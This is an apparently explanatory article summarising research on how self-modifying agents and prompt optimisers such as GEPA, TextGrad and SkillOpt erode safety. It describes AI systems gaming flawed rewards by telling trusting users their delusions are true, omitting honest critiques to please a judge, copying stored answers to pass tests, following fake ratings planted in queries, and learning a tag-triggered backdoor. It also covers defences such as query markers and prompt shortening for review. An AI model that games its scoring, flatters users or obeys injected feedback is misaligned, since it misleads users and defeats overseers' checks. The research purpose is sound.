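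On RedCode-Gen, the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and its attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though nothing in the new arrangement looks dangerous. In the paper's example, the request was for a program to send spam through hijacked computers. Two of the three answers only pretended to contact the criminals' server. The third contained working code for it, and the agent chose it because this answer followed the request most fully. A selection step that picks the most complete answer will improve malicious code as well as ordinary code.

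Asking three times also gives a model three chances not to refuse. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% observed. The three answers are unlikely to be independent because they respond to the same request, so the real explanation is probably more complicated. Still, a selector that picks any other answer over a refusal would produce a large drop in refusals even if the underlying model had not changed.

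The researchers conclude that this model was more susceptible to the new workflow than to stored memories, which they tested separately. Its attack success rate rose more with the workflow (28.7 percentage points, compared with 21.9), but its refusal rate fell slightly more with the memories (34.4 points, compared with 30.7). Both results come from one fairly old model that already complied with most malicious requests, so they are weak evidence of how a model that starts out refusing nearly all of them would behave.

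### Results on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models, but not the workflow test. It is not an independent replication, because it also comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and shares an author, Shao, with the original study.

The table shows the share of unsafe outcomes. The memory figures are averages over the four fields, and the reminders are warnings added to the agent's instructions.

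| Model | No memory | With memory | Memory and reminder | Reused tool | Reused tool and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 62.5% | 32.5% | 24% | 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 15% | 65% | 65% | 40% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 10% | 67.5% | 57.5% | 44% | – |
| Qwen3-Max | 12.5% | 72.5% | 70% | 44% | 36% |
| Grok 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 57.5% | 48% | 32% |
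| MiniMax M2.1 | 12.5% | 75% | 62.5% | 52% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% | 56% | 16% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 20% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 32% | 32% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 52% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20% | 80% | 52.5% | 44% | 32% |

Memory had the same effect on ten of the 11 models. The effect was strongest in customer service, where all ten acted unsafely in at least 90% of cases. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers, and the report doesn't explain why. In the OpenClaw tests, however, planted memories misled it more often than any other model, so its resistance to a misleading record of ratings evidently doesn't extend to false facts.

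Even without memory, ten of the newer models gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of the sales cases, whereas the older models in the 2025 baselines gave none. The prompts or the judging may have changed, so the two sets of results don't show whether models have improved.

The average failure rate for reused tools was 43%, lower than the 65.5% reported in 2025, but Liu and colleagues counted a failure only if the agent reused a saved tool. The rate they report was zero by definition before the agents began saving tools, because an agent with no saved tools can't reuse one. Newer models were only somewhat better at rejecting disguised malicious code. They adopted it in 82% to 95% of cases, compared with 93% to nearly 100% in 2025.

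Self-modification wasn't always harmful. Liu and colleagues also let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook for 48 hours, then gave four models a SOUL.md that one of the agents had rewritten there. Prompt injections succeeded less often than before against all four models, perhaps because many Moltbook posts discuss security. However, each model faced only 30 attacks, and two of the four improved by just one attack.

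### How far reminders and checks restored safety

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change they could test. For memory, they reminded the agent that past cases are for reference only and that it must decide for itself.

| What changed | Remedy | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Extra safety training | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
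| Memory, coding agent | Reminder | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, four fields | Reminder | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Safety instruction in the selection step | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory reminder didn't reduce the number of bugs the coding agent fixed, so there is little reason not to use it. But none of the remedies fully restored an agent's original behaviour. On the newer models, a similar reminder cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 66% to 53%, although Seed-OSS-36B got slightly worse.

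Letting an agent correct its memories worked better. Xie and colleagues gave models a tool for rewriting misleading memories. For questions that didn't otherwise involve tools, the models could also search the web to check those memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers to these questions fell from 67% to 19% in the first round. In the tasks with tools, where it had no web search, the rate fell only from 74.7% to 54.2%. An agent can look up a medical claim more easily than it can find out whether a past way of working was a good one.

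Asking Qwen3-235B to assess an outside software project's safety before adopting it raised the model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69%. Newer models varied widely in how they responded to a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted 3% of the malicious projects with a warning and 86% without one, while Kimi K2 still adopted 87% with a warning. The warning helped much less with tools the agents had written themselves, perhaps because those tools contained no malicious code to find.

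Shao and colleagues proposed two checks for tools that agents make themselves, but tested neither. Software would scan each new tool for flaws before the agent saved it, and a second model would judge whether the tool was safe before each reuse. The second check matters because nearly half of the unsafe cases in their test involved a tool that had no flaws.

Mao and colleagues tested a similar pair of checks on skills in OpenClaw. Their system, SafeEvolve, removes unsafe passages when the agent writes a skill, and later retires skills that lead to harm. It cut harm in new sessions from 21.3% of tasks to 4%, but also reduced task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version allowed harm in 5.3% of tasks and kept completion at 52%. With SecureClaw, an existing security add-on with fixed rules, the agent completed 60% of its tasks and caused harm in 4.7%, only one task in 150 more than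 with SafeEvolve. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that agents loaded unsafe skills less often, in 8.7% of tasks compared with 24.7%.

That advantage could matter over time, because an unsafe skill stays with the agent even if it does no harm at first. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that controls which block an action usually leave in place the memory or workflow that led to it. So an operator who stops one bad refund still has an agent that favours refunds. Shao and colleagues recommend recording every change an agent makes to itself, running safety tests before the change takes effect and keeping earlier versions to return to, but they didn't test these measures either. Returning to an earlier version would also erase anything useful the agent had learnt since, unless the operator could find the entry that caused the trouble.

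## A prompt optimiser that learns to exploit its reward

An agent that remembers its ratings can drift towards whatever people rate highly. A prompt optimiser creates the same pressure by design, because it rewrites the system prompt to raise a score, called the proxy reward. The true reward would measure what the developers want, but they usually can't calculate it for every answer. Where the two rewards differ, the optimiser can add a standing instruction that exploits the flaw in the scoring.

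### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimiser of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto. It uses two language models, a working model that does the tasks, following the system prompt, and a rewriting model that proposes changes to that prompt. Neither model's weights change.

1. GEPA starts a pool with one system prompt, often a very plain one, and scores it on a set of held-out tasks.

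2. It picks a prompt from the pool, and the working model uses it to try a small batch of training tasks.

3. The rewriting model receives the prompt, the attempts, their scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. It looks for the cause of the low scores and writes a new prompt.

4. The working model tries the same batch again with the new prompt. If the average score doesn't rise, GEPA discards the new prompt.

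5. If the score does rise, GEPA tests the new prompt on the held-out tasks and adds it to the pool.

6. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget of trial runs. It then returns the prompt with the best average on the held-out tasks.

At step 2, GEPA chooses a prompt to improve from those that have the top score on at least one held-out task. It drops any that another prompt equals or beats on all of these tasks, then draws one at random, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. A prompt that is mediocre overall but unusually good at one kind of problem can therefore contribute. On four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always improving the current best prompt raised it by only 6.1 points, because the search tended to get stuck.

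GEPA is an alternative to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise its score. Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while reinforcement learning raised it to 48.9. GEPA needed about 3,900 trial runs per benchmark on average, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. GEPA also works on commercial models whose weights the operator can't change.

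Most of those benchmarks have answers that software can check, so a higher score usually meant better work. Even when answers can be checked, GEPA can fail. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave it a defective starting prompt for a set of school maths problems, and its rewriting lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%.

### An invented example with ten users

Suppose people ask an assistant about doubtful ideas, such as whether a parked car is spying on them. The operator tests each prompt on ten held-out users. Five are sceptical of AI and rate answers sensibly. The other five trust it completely and give high ratings to answers that agree with them. An honest answer has a true reward of 0.8 for any user, and an answer that agrees with a false belief has a true reward of 0.1.

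A prompt in the pool produces honest answers, which score well with sceptical users and badly with trusting ones. The rewriting model uses these scores to propose a prompt that instructs the agent to stay honest with sceptical users and agree with trusting ones.

| Prompt | Proxy, sceptical users | Proxy, trusting users | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
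| Flatters trusting users | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The second prompt's proxy reward is (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.85, so GEPA ranks it higher. Its true reward is (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.45. This is reward hacking, since the proxy reward has nearly doubled while the true reward has fallen by almost half.

GEPA's selection rule drops the honest prompt from the candidates for further rewriting, because the flattering prompt ties with it on the five sceptical users and beats it on the other five. Testing on held-out users can expose a prompt that works only on the batch it came from, but it doesn't help here because the same flawed ratings determine the score on both sets of users.

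### Three environments with flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested what GEPA does when the reward has a known flaw. They built three environments, each a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The working model was always Qwen3-30B-A3B. The rewriting model was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the run.

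Hinted MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The hint might be an expert's supposed opinion or a line of metadata. On questions with a hint, the proxy reward goes to the hinted answer.

Targeted Sycophancy is similar to the invented example. Simulated users ask about delusional ideas, and notes on their earlier conversations show how much they trust AI. The proxy reward depends on sensible criteria for users who are sceptical of AI, such as offering a realistic explanation and mentioning the lack of evidence, but on how fully the answer agrees with the user for those who trust it.

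In Word Chain, the model has to connect two words through a series of common phrases, then list reasons why each link might be invalid. Another language model reads the whole answer and judges the links. An honest list of weaknesses can lead the judge to reject the chain, so the model can get a higher reward by leaving the list out.

GEPA generally increased hacking and lowered the true reward. The table shows the prompts with the highest proxy reward in each environment. The hacking rate is the share of answers that used the exploit, counting only tasks where it was available.

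| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (one prompt for each of six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These are the extremes, and a typical run did less damage. In Word Chain, the average hacking rate after optimisation was 47%. True rewards in Hinted MMLU are low because the hints are always wrong. A model that follows every hint gets half the questions wrong and can't average more than 0.5.

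The winning Targeted Sycophancy prompt explicitly instructs the model to sort users by how much they trust AI. The model is to confirm trusting users' ideas enthusiastically, with scientific-sounding support and no hint of doubt, but tell other users that no evidence supports their idea and advise them to see a professional.

### Finding the exploit in the prompt

Biddulph and Carroll also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same flawed rewards. Reinforcement learning stores what the model learns in its weights, which nobody can read directly, so developers often look for signs of hacking in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. To compare this reasoning with the optimised prompts, the researchers had GPT-5 judge, for each answer that used an exploit, whether the trained model's reasoning or the optimised prompt stated an intention to use it.

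Among models that hacked often, the judge found the exploit more reliably in the prompts than in the trained models' reasoning in all three environments. The difference was greatest in Word Chain, where, at hacking rates above 60%, the judge found the exploit in the prompt for 93% of hacked answers when the researchers had told the rewriting model to look for exploits, and in the trained models' reasoning for 1%. In Targeted Sycophancy, the judge found it in the reasoning for about 45% of hacked answers from the models that hacked most. The researchers estimate that Claude Opus 5, a more generous judge of such reasoning, would have found it in about 75%, still a lower rate than for prompts. The difference was smaller in Hinted MMLU, partly because Qwen tends to mention a hint whether or not it follows it.

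The judge was fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled 90 of the prompts and pieces of reasoning it had judged, and its decisions matched their labels 91% of the time.

The comparison favours prompts, because the researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning. Complicated exploits, such as cheating on a programming task, need planning that often shows up in the reasoning. For these, the researchers expect an optimised prompt to reveal about as much as the reasoning does.

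### Removing the offending lines

Once someone has found an exploit in a prompt, they can delete it, which isn't possible with a habit stored in a model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll used Gemini 3 Pro in place of a human editor to do this. They gave it the optimised prompt and a description of the exploit, and it removed the instructions that caused the exploit and left the rest. In one Targeted Sycophancy prompt, it deleted the instructions to sort users and flatter the trusting ones, so the instructions for sceptical users then applied to everyone.

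In all three environments, the edit reduced hacking and raised the true reward. The averages for Word Chain were as follows.

| Version of the prompt | Hacking rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| After GEPA | 47.0% | 0.392 |
| Edited, with a description of the exploit | 24.7% | 0.492 |
| Edited, with only a general definition of reward hacking | 43.4% | 0.412 |

The edit roughly halved the hacking rate when Gemini had a specific description of what to look for. A general definition worked about as well in two of the environments but had little effect in Word Chain. Gemini had left in instructions not to include a critique, because nothing in the prompt showed that users would always ask for one. A human editor who read the system prompt without seeing the users' requests could make the same mistake.

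Removing an exploit also lowers the proxy reward. In the invented example, deleting the flattery would cut the proxy reward from 0.85 to 0.45 and restore the true reward to 0.8. An operator who watched only the proxy reward would think the edit had broken the assistant. If the optimiser kept running with the same ratings, it would probably add the flattery back.

### Whether optimisers find exploits without being asked

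Most of these runs don't show what an ordinary optimiser would do, because in three of the four versions of GEPA tested, the researchers explicitly told the rewriting model to include any reward-hacking strategies that raised the score. They also assured it that the setting was simulated and nobody would be harmed. They did this because the models seemed reluctant to suggest such strategies, probably because of their safety training. All of the top-scoring prompts in the results above came from these three versions.

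The fourth version had no such instructions. It readily learnt to follow the hints in Hinted MMLU, but in each of the other two environments only one of its nine runs produced a hacking rate above 60%. The Word Chain run is a warning for reviewers, because the judge found the exploit in its prompts for only 32% of hacked answers. Biddulph and Carroll point out that this is still higher than the 1% for reinforcement learning. The result also suggests that an optimiser which finds an exploit by itself may describe it less explicitly than one instructed to report it, though a single run is very little evidence.

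The experiments covered one working model and simple exploits, and none of the tasks involved an agent acting in a deployed system. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is the main source on agents in deployed systems. It describes several months of running prompt optimisers on commercial work, mostly contract review. Its single author has released neither the systems nor the data, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases.

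In one of Wahi's cases, a language model judged whether an agent had explained a contract problem properly, and it gave too much weight to certain keywords. Although nobody told the optimiser about this, it arrived at a prompt that put a stock introduction full of those keywords in front of every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying problems didn't change. The harm was smaller than in the flattery example because the true reward merely didn't improve, but the operator would have seen a great success.

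In another case, optimisation did make the agent worse. The software that converted human reviewers' comments into reference answers had a bug, and it labelled an agreement without the required tax clauses as acceptable. The agent rightly objected to the agreement and lost marks, and the optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The bug was accidental, but someone could exploit the same weakness by corrupting the scores on purpose.

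In one case, the optimiser took a prompt for rating the quality of software from 1 to 5 and replaced all the rating criteria with a placeholder. The scoring software couldn't interpret the model's answers, so it recorded a 3 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original prompt's scattered 4s and 5s, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The optimiser therefore selected the prompt without criteria.

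### A prompt that grew from 5 lines to 195

Even when the scoring is accurate, an optimiser can fit a prompt too closely to its test tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, July 2026) compared three optimisers on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The three researchers work for RELAI, which makes one of the optimisers.

Each optimiser had 200 trial runs to improve an agent running GPT-5.5 on 12 hard tasks. The researchers then added 10 new tasks, tested the agent on all 22, and gave each optimiser another 200 runs on the full set. Meta Harness changes the software around the model. RELAI-VCL can change that software and the prompt, and rejects any change that breaks something the agent could already do. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

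| Optimiser | First 12 tasks, after first round | All 22 tasks, before second round | All 22 tasks, after second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's system prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second. Some of the new text was general advice. The rest included lessons for particular tasks, labelled with the tasks' names and containing exact file locations, error messages and expected outputs. There were three such lessons after the first round and five after the second. These details help an agent that is given the same task again, but they take up context space during every other task.

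After the first round, each agent attempted all 22 tasks twice. The agent with GEPA's prompt succeeded in 24 of its 44 attempts (54.5%), and the unoptimised agent succeeded in 25 (56.8%). On the ten new tasks alone, the figures work out at 7 successes out of 20 with GEPA's prompt and 10 without it. These samples are too small to prove much. The prompt itself is better evidence of overfitting because it contains task names.

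RELAI's own product came out best, so an independent repetition would be useful. The winning agent's instructions contain no task names, but they tell it to look for the scripts that check its work. GEPA's lesson on setting up a web server includes similar advice. Finding such a script can help on a benchmark, but there usually won't be one when an agent is doing a customer's work.

Agrawal and colleagues described GEPA's prompts as compact, up to 9.2 times shorter than those of an older optimiser. The older optimiser fills its prompts with worked examples, so GEPA's prompts can be much shorter and still grow with every round.

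### What a human reviewer can and can't catch

Each GEPA run ends with one prompt, and Biddulph (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, argues that a person should be able to inspect it carefully. Careful inspection is plausible for a page of text that changes once a month, but harder if the optimiser runs every night and the prompt has nearly 200 lines, most of them harmless.

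Biddulph and Carroll developed a way to shorten prompts before review. Gemini 3 Pro divides the prompt into pieces and, in each of 20 rounds, suggests five sets of pieces to remove. Software scores each shorter version, and Gemini uses the results to choose what to try next. The reviewer gets the versions with the best combinations of length and proxy reward.

In every environment, this could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the proxy reward, and the shorter prompts revealed the exploit just as often. The best Word Chain prompt shrank from 1,787 characters to 663, and its proxy reward rose from 0.63 to 0.65. A reviewer reading the shorter prompt sees mostly the instructions that earn the score, including the one never to express doubt.

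It is safer to use the shortened prompt as a guide to the long one than to replace the long one with it, because the method keeps whatever raises the proxy reward and will readily delete a precaution that the reward doesn't measure. In Hinted MMLU, some of the shortened prompts no longer included the instruction to work out the correct answer when there was no hint.

Reading a prompt can also miss the hacking it causes, even when the prompt has been shortened. A few prompts caused hacking without describing it, usually after Gemini had removed the main instruction but left traces of it. One still told the model to use technical jargon, and the model went on supporting users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another described the model as a machine for dealing with a grading script, which made it copy the script's answer more often. The style lines that xAI blamed for Grok's outburst also looked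 harmless.

Agrawal and colleagues produced a more extreme example by running GEPA in reverse, to find a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition maths. The resulting prompt added a few irrelevant facts about honey, rivers and dolphins to an ordinary instruction. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model began to end its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. A reviewer might well have removed the facts as clutter, but could hardly have predicted their effect. Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an operator can read, compare and restore versions of a prompt, but a small change in wording can still have a large effect.

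An optimised prompt may also leave out an exploit because the model already uses it without being told to. In an early version of Word Chain, Qwen rarely criticised its own answers whatever its instructions were, so the prompt did not need to discourage self-criticism.

A reviewer can't always tell from a rule's wording whether it is sound. Suppose an optimised prompt tells an agent to reject contracts longer than 24 months. The limit may come from the company's policy, or the optimiser may have inferred it from three failed test cases that happened to involve longer contracts. Wahi points out that the two rules can be worded identically, so a reviewer needs to know where each one came from.

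For these reasons, Wahi's system checks each proposed change with ordinary code and tests, and doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the prompt. The code limits the number of edits and examples, looks for instructions to open files or run commands, and makes sure the agent's answers will still have the right format. A language model then reviews the text, but it can't overrule a rejection by the code. Finally, the system repeats the tests and reverses the change if the pass rate has fallen.

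Wahi counts 13 occasions over roughly 50 rounds of optimisation when these automatic checks stopped or reversed something. In six of these, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A person reading the same text might have approved those changes too. The count also includes the prompt with the placeholder, although Wahi writes elsewhere in the paper that only a human audit caught it.

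Wahi also recommends planting a test case that no honest agent can pass. One test set included such a case by accident, and it exposed agents that were copying the answers stored on the machine. They scored 100%, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files.

None of this would necessarily have caught the agent that filled its explanations with keywords. Wahi suggests that held-out cases reveal the worst examples of this, but if the same judge scores those cases, the keywords will raise their scores too. The precision figure revealed the problem because it measured the agent's work separately from the judge's opinion of its explanations.

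### Products that change their own instructions

Several products already use an agent's past work to revise the text or software that guides it. Wang and colleagues list LangSmith Engine, which groups records of an agent's work by type of failure and proposes fixes, and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research that writes and reorganises its own skills. Anthropic's Dreaming feature consolidates what an agent has learnt over many sessions. None of these three is described as going as far as GEPA, which rewrites the whole system prompt to raise a score. Motus, from LithosAI, seems to come closest, because it optimises an agent's memory and the software around the model directly from records of real use.

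According to Wang and colleagues, systems like these generally check an update only after making it, if they check it at all. They may test it on held-out tasks, try it alongside the existing version or have a person review the proposed change. Operators can face this problem without buying a product, because GEPA's code is public and works with any model that accepts a system prompt.

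## False feedback given to prompt optimisers

A prompt optimiser can exploit a flawed score even without an attacker. Outsiders may also be able to steer it, because it often learns from material supplied by users or other companies. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone with no access to the model, the optimiser or the system prompt could still make the finished prompt less safe.

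### Two ways to mislead an optimiser

An optimiser needs example queries and some judgement of the answers, and an attacker can corrupt either. If a company uses customers' requests to improve its assistant's prompt, any customer can add harmful ones. For privacy reasons, the company's staff may see only the overall results, not the requests.

The scores given to a prompt optimiser can come from hired reviewers, another language model or an outside scoring service. Someone who controls one of these can give high scores to bad answers. A false score is hard to detect because it is only a number, with no explanation attached.

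In practice, queries and judgements often reach the optimiser together. LangChain's *How to Optimize a Prompt* describes a tool that rewrites a system prompt using past conversations, some with a score and a comment attached. The model doing the rewriting therefore receives both users' words and the feedback on them as text, and has to tell them apart.

### How the experiment worked

Zhao and colleagues used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 both to answer the queries and to rewrite the prompt. Their optimiser was TextGrad, in which a model writes a critique of the answers and then uses it to write a new prompt. The starting prompt was one sentence telling the model to be a helpful assistant.

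The queries came from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. The researchers randomly chose 100 for training and 300 for testing. At each of 50 steps, the model answered 10 training queries, a scoring model rated the answers, and TextGrad rewrote the prompt. That makes 500 answers, so each training query came up about five times.

The attack success rate (ASR) in this experiment is the share of test requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier and some fixed rules. The main result of each run is the change in this rate:

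ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

ASR₀ is the rate with the starting prompt, and the other values are the rates after each step. The researchers took the highest value because there is no standard number of steps, so an operator might stop at the worst step.

ΔASR therefore measures the most dangerous prompt in a run, not the final one. A run that produces a dangerous prompt at step 20 and a safe one at step 21 gets the same ΔASR as a run that stays equally dangerous to the end. Because ΔASR uses the highest of 50 measurements, chance variation also tends to raise it. A negative ΔASR is thus a stronger result than it looks, because it means that all 50 prompts were safer than the original.

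### Results

| What the attacker did | What the score measured | Initial ASR | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied harmful queries | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Supplied harmful queries | Helpfulness, on a stricter definition | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Supplied harmful queries | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Replaced the score | Harm | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Replaced the score, with the optimiser Trace | Harm | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
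| Replaced the score, with GPT-5.1 | Harm | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Put false feedback in the queries | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Put false feedback in the queries | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Same, with a tenth of the data poisoned | Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Same as the 0.23 run, with queries marked | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The researchers ran each experiment once, and the same model with the same starting prompt scored 0.07 in some runs and 0.08 in others, so small differences mean little.

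Harmful queries alone did no damage when the score measured helpfulness. After the first batch, the rewriting model added instructions to refuse such queries, although its only stated goal was to make the answers more helpful.

Replacing the score did the most damage. The rewriting model was still told to improve helpfulness, but the score it received was higher when the answers were more harmful. At the worst step, 54% of the test requests got harmful answers. The prompt at that step said to ignore safety rules and never refuse, which anyone reading it would have noticed.

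The danger varied a lot within a run. After one pass through the training queries, the prompt made the score the sole authority on what to refuse, but after the second pass it again allowed refusals of requests forbidden by law or the platform's rules.

The paper also gives a mean score for each run, apparently an average over the steps. When the score measured harm, the means were far below the peaks: 0.18 against 0.54 with TextGrad, 0.08 against 0.53 with Trace, and 0.02 against 0.24 with GPT-5.1. With Trace, the mean was no higher than the starting value, so its typical prompt was about as safe as the original. An operator who stopped at a random step would probably have got a much safer prompt than ΔASR suggests.

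But many optimisers choose the final prompt by its score rather than stopping at random. GEPA, for example, returns the prompt with the best score on held-out tasks. If an attacker has made that score reward harm, GEPA will return the most harmful prompt from the whole run.

### Choosing a score is a safety decision

Nobody tampered with the score in the first three runs in the table. These runs used the same kind of harmful queries and differed only in what the operator chose to measure. Measuring correctness instead of helpfulness raised ΔASR from −0.02 to 0.18.

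Zhao and colleagues think the helpfulness score also reflected whether an answer was harmless. If so, it would have rewarded the optimiser for keeping the refusals, even though the operator had not asked for them. A correctness score doesn't reward refusals in this way, because dangerous instructions can be entirely correct. The stricter helpfulness score, from a model meant to judge helpfulness separately from harm, had much the same effect as the correctness score.

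The operator's choice, made without malicious intent, made a difference of 0.20. This was nearly as large as the 0.25 difference from adding false feedback to the queries when the helpfulness score was used. When the researchers combined the correctness score with false feedback, ΔASR reached 0.48, the same as when the attacker controlled the score completely.

An operator might reasonably optimise a research assistant or a programming tool for correctness without ever thinking of the choice as affecting safety. Any public assistant also receives some harmful requests, even without an organised attack. However, all the training queries in these runs were harmful, and the researchers didn't test the correctness score on an ordinary mixture of requests, where the effect could be much smaller.

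An operator could add a penalty for harmful answers to the score, but a large gain in correctness might outweigh it. A separate test that every new prompt has to pass would avoid this. The researchers in effect ran such a test when they measured the attack success rate (ASR) after each step.

### False feedback inside a query

In what the researchers call the fake reward attack, a user who can't access the real score adds invented ratings to their own queries so that harmful answers appear to have done well. This is a form of indirect prompt injection that targets the model rewriting the prompt rather than the one answering the user. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the assistant.

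The optimiser still received the genuine helpfulness scores, but ΔASR rose to 0.23. The rate of harmful answers rose in only 44% of steps, compared with 49% in the run that became safer, so the dangerous prompts probably came from a few large jumps rather than a steady climb.

The false feedback also lowered the average helpfulness score slightly, from 0.61 to 0.57. The researchers suggest that operators could treat such a decline as a warning, but it would be easy to miss because the operator would see a modest improvement on the starting prompt's score of 0.55 and have no run without false feedback to compare it with.

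In a more realistic test, nine-tenths of the queries came from a mostly harmless collection and one-tenth from HarmBench, so each batch had about one harmful query. ΔASR was 0.10. The paper compares this with the −0.02 from its first run, but that run used only harmful queries, which had led the rewriting model to add safety instructions. Batches of mostly ordinary queries might not have had that effect. The researchers report no run on the same mixture without false feedback, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.10 came from the attack.

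False feedback that succeeds changes the system prompt for every user, and deleting the poisoned queries afterwards doesn't restore the old one.

### Marking where a query ends

The researchers' defence puts a marker before and after each query, so that the rewriting model can identify any rating between the markers as part of the user's text. This cut ΔASR from 0.23 to 0.07. The defence adds only a few tokens, and the operator doesn't have to read or filter queries.

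The idea is close to the simplest method in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), which marks the start and end of an untrusted document and tells the model not to follow any instructions between those marks. A stronger version repeats a special mark throughout the document, so the model doesn't have to rely on the boundary marks alone. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the stronger version on an optimiser.

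The model can still ignore the markers. The highest ASR with the defence was 0.15, about twice the starting rate. The researchers used the same attack with and without the markers, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

The defence does not help when the score itself is the problem. If an attacker has taken over the scoring service, the false score appears where the real one should, outside the markers. If the operator has chosen a score that ignores safety, harmful queries can do damage without containing any false feedback.

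The researchers didn't measure whether the prompts made the assistant better or worse at ordinary work. The paper says the defence doesn't reduce the assistant's usefulness, because the average helpfulness score returned to 0.61, but that score came from answers to harmful requests.

To guard against a corrupted score, they suggest using several independent measures and investigating when these disagree, but they do not test this. The approach should help if an attacker controls only one of the measures. It would be less useful against false feedback in queries, because all the genuine scores would still be accurate.

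### Newer models and agents

The experiment used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, and measured harmful answers in a chat, not the actions of an agent with tools. A prompt that makes a model answer dangerous questions won't necessarily make an agent leak files or send money.

The paper includes only one run on a newer model, GPT-5.1. Its ASR started below 1% and peaked at 24%, when the attacker had replaced the score. GPT-5.1 was much safer than the older models both at the start and at its worst, but it was still clearly vulnerable. The researchers didn't try the fake reward attack on it.

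*When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest later study. It used GPT-5.6 Luna and an optimiser called SkillOpt, which rewrites a saved skill that the model receives before each task. SkillOpt compares the model's answers with reference answers. The attacker could supply some of the questions and their reference answers, as could happen when an operator takes test questions from a public collection.

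The attack was designed to teach the model to give a fixed phrase whenever a question carried a certain tag, a harmless but wrong habit. Of the 400 training questions, 30% had the tag and a false reference answer. In all three runs, the finished skill contained this rule. The model gave the phrase for all 200 tagged test questions and for none of the 200 ordinary ones.

Security researchers call such a hidden, conditional behaviour a backdoor. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this one. In the run that allowed a direct comparison, Koh and colleagues found that the model got 169 of 200 ordinary questions right with the poisoned skill and 171 with a clean one. Reading the skill would have worked better, because the rule was written there in plain words. Deleting the rule stopped the behaviour completely and left accuracy unchanged.

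SkillOpt adopts a new version of the skill only if it scores higher on a separate, clean set of questions. The harmless-looking rule could still get through because SkillOpt tests several edits together, so a useful edit can raise the score enough for both to be adopted. In a follow-up experiment, adding the rule alone left the score at 0.17, while adding a useful edit raised it to about 0.37 with or without the rule. Testing each edit separately might prevent this, though the researchers haven't tried it as a defence.

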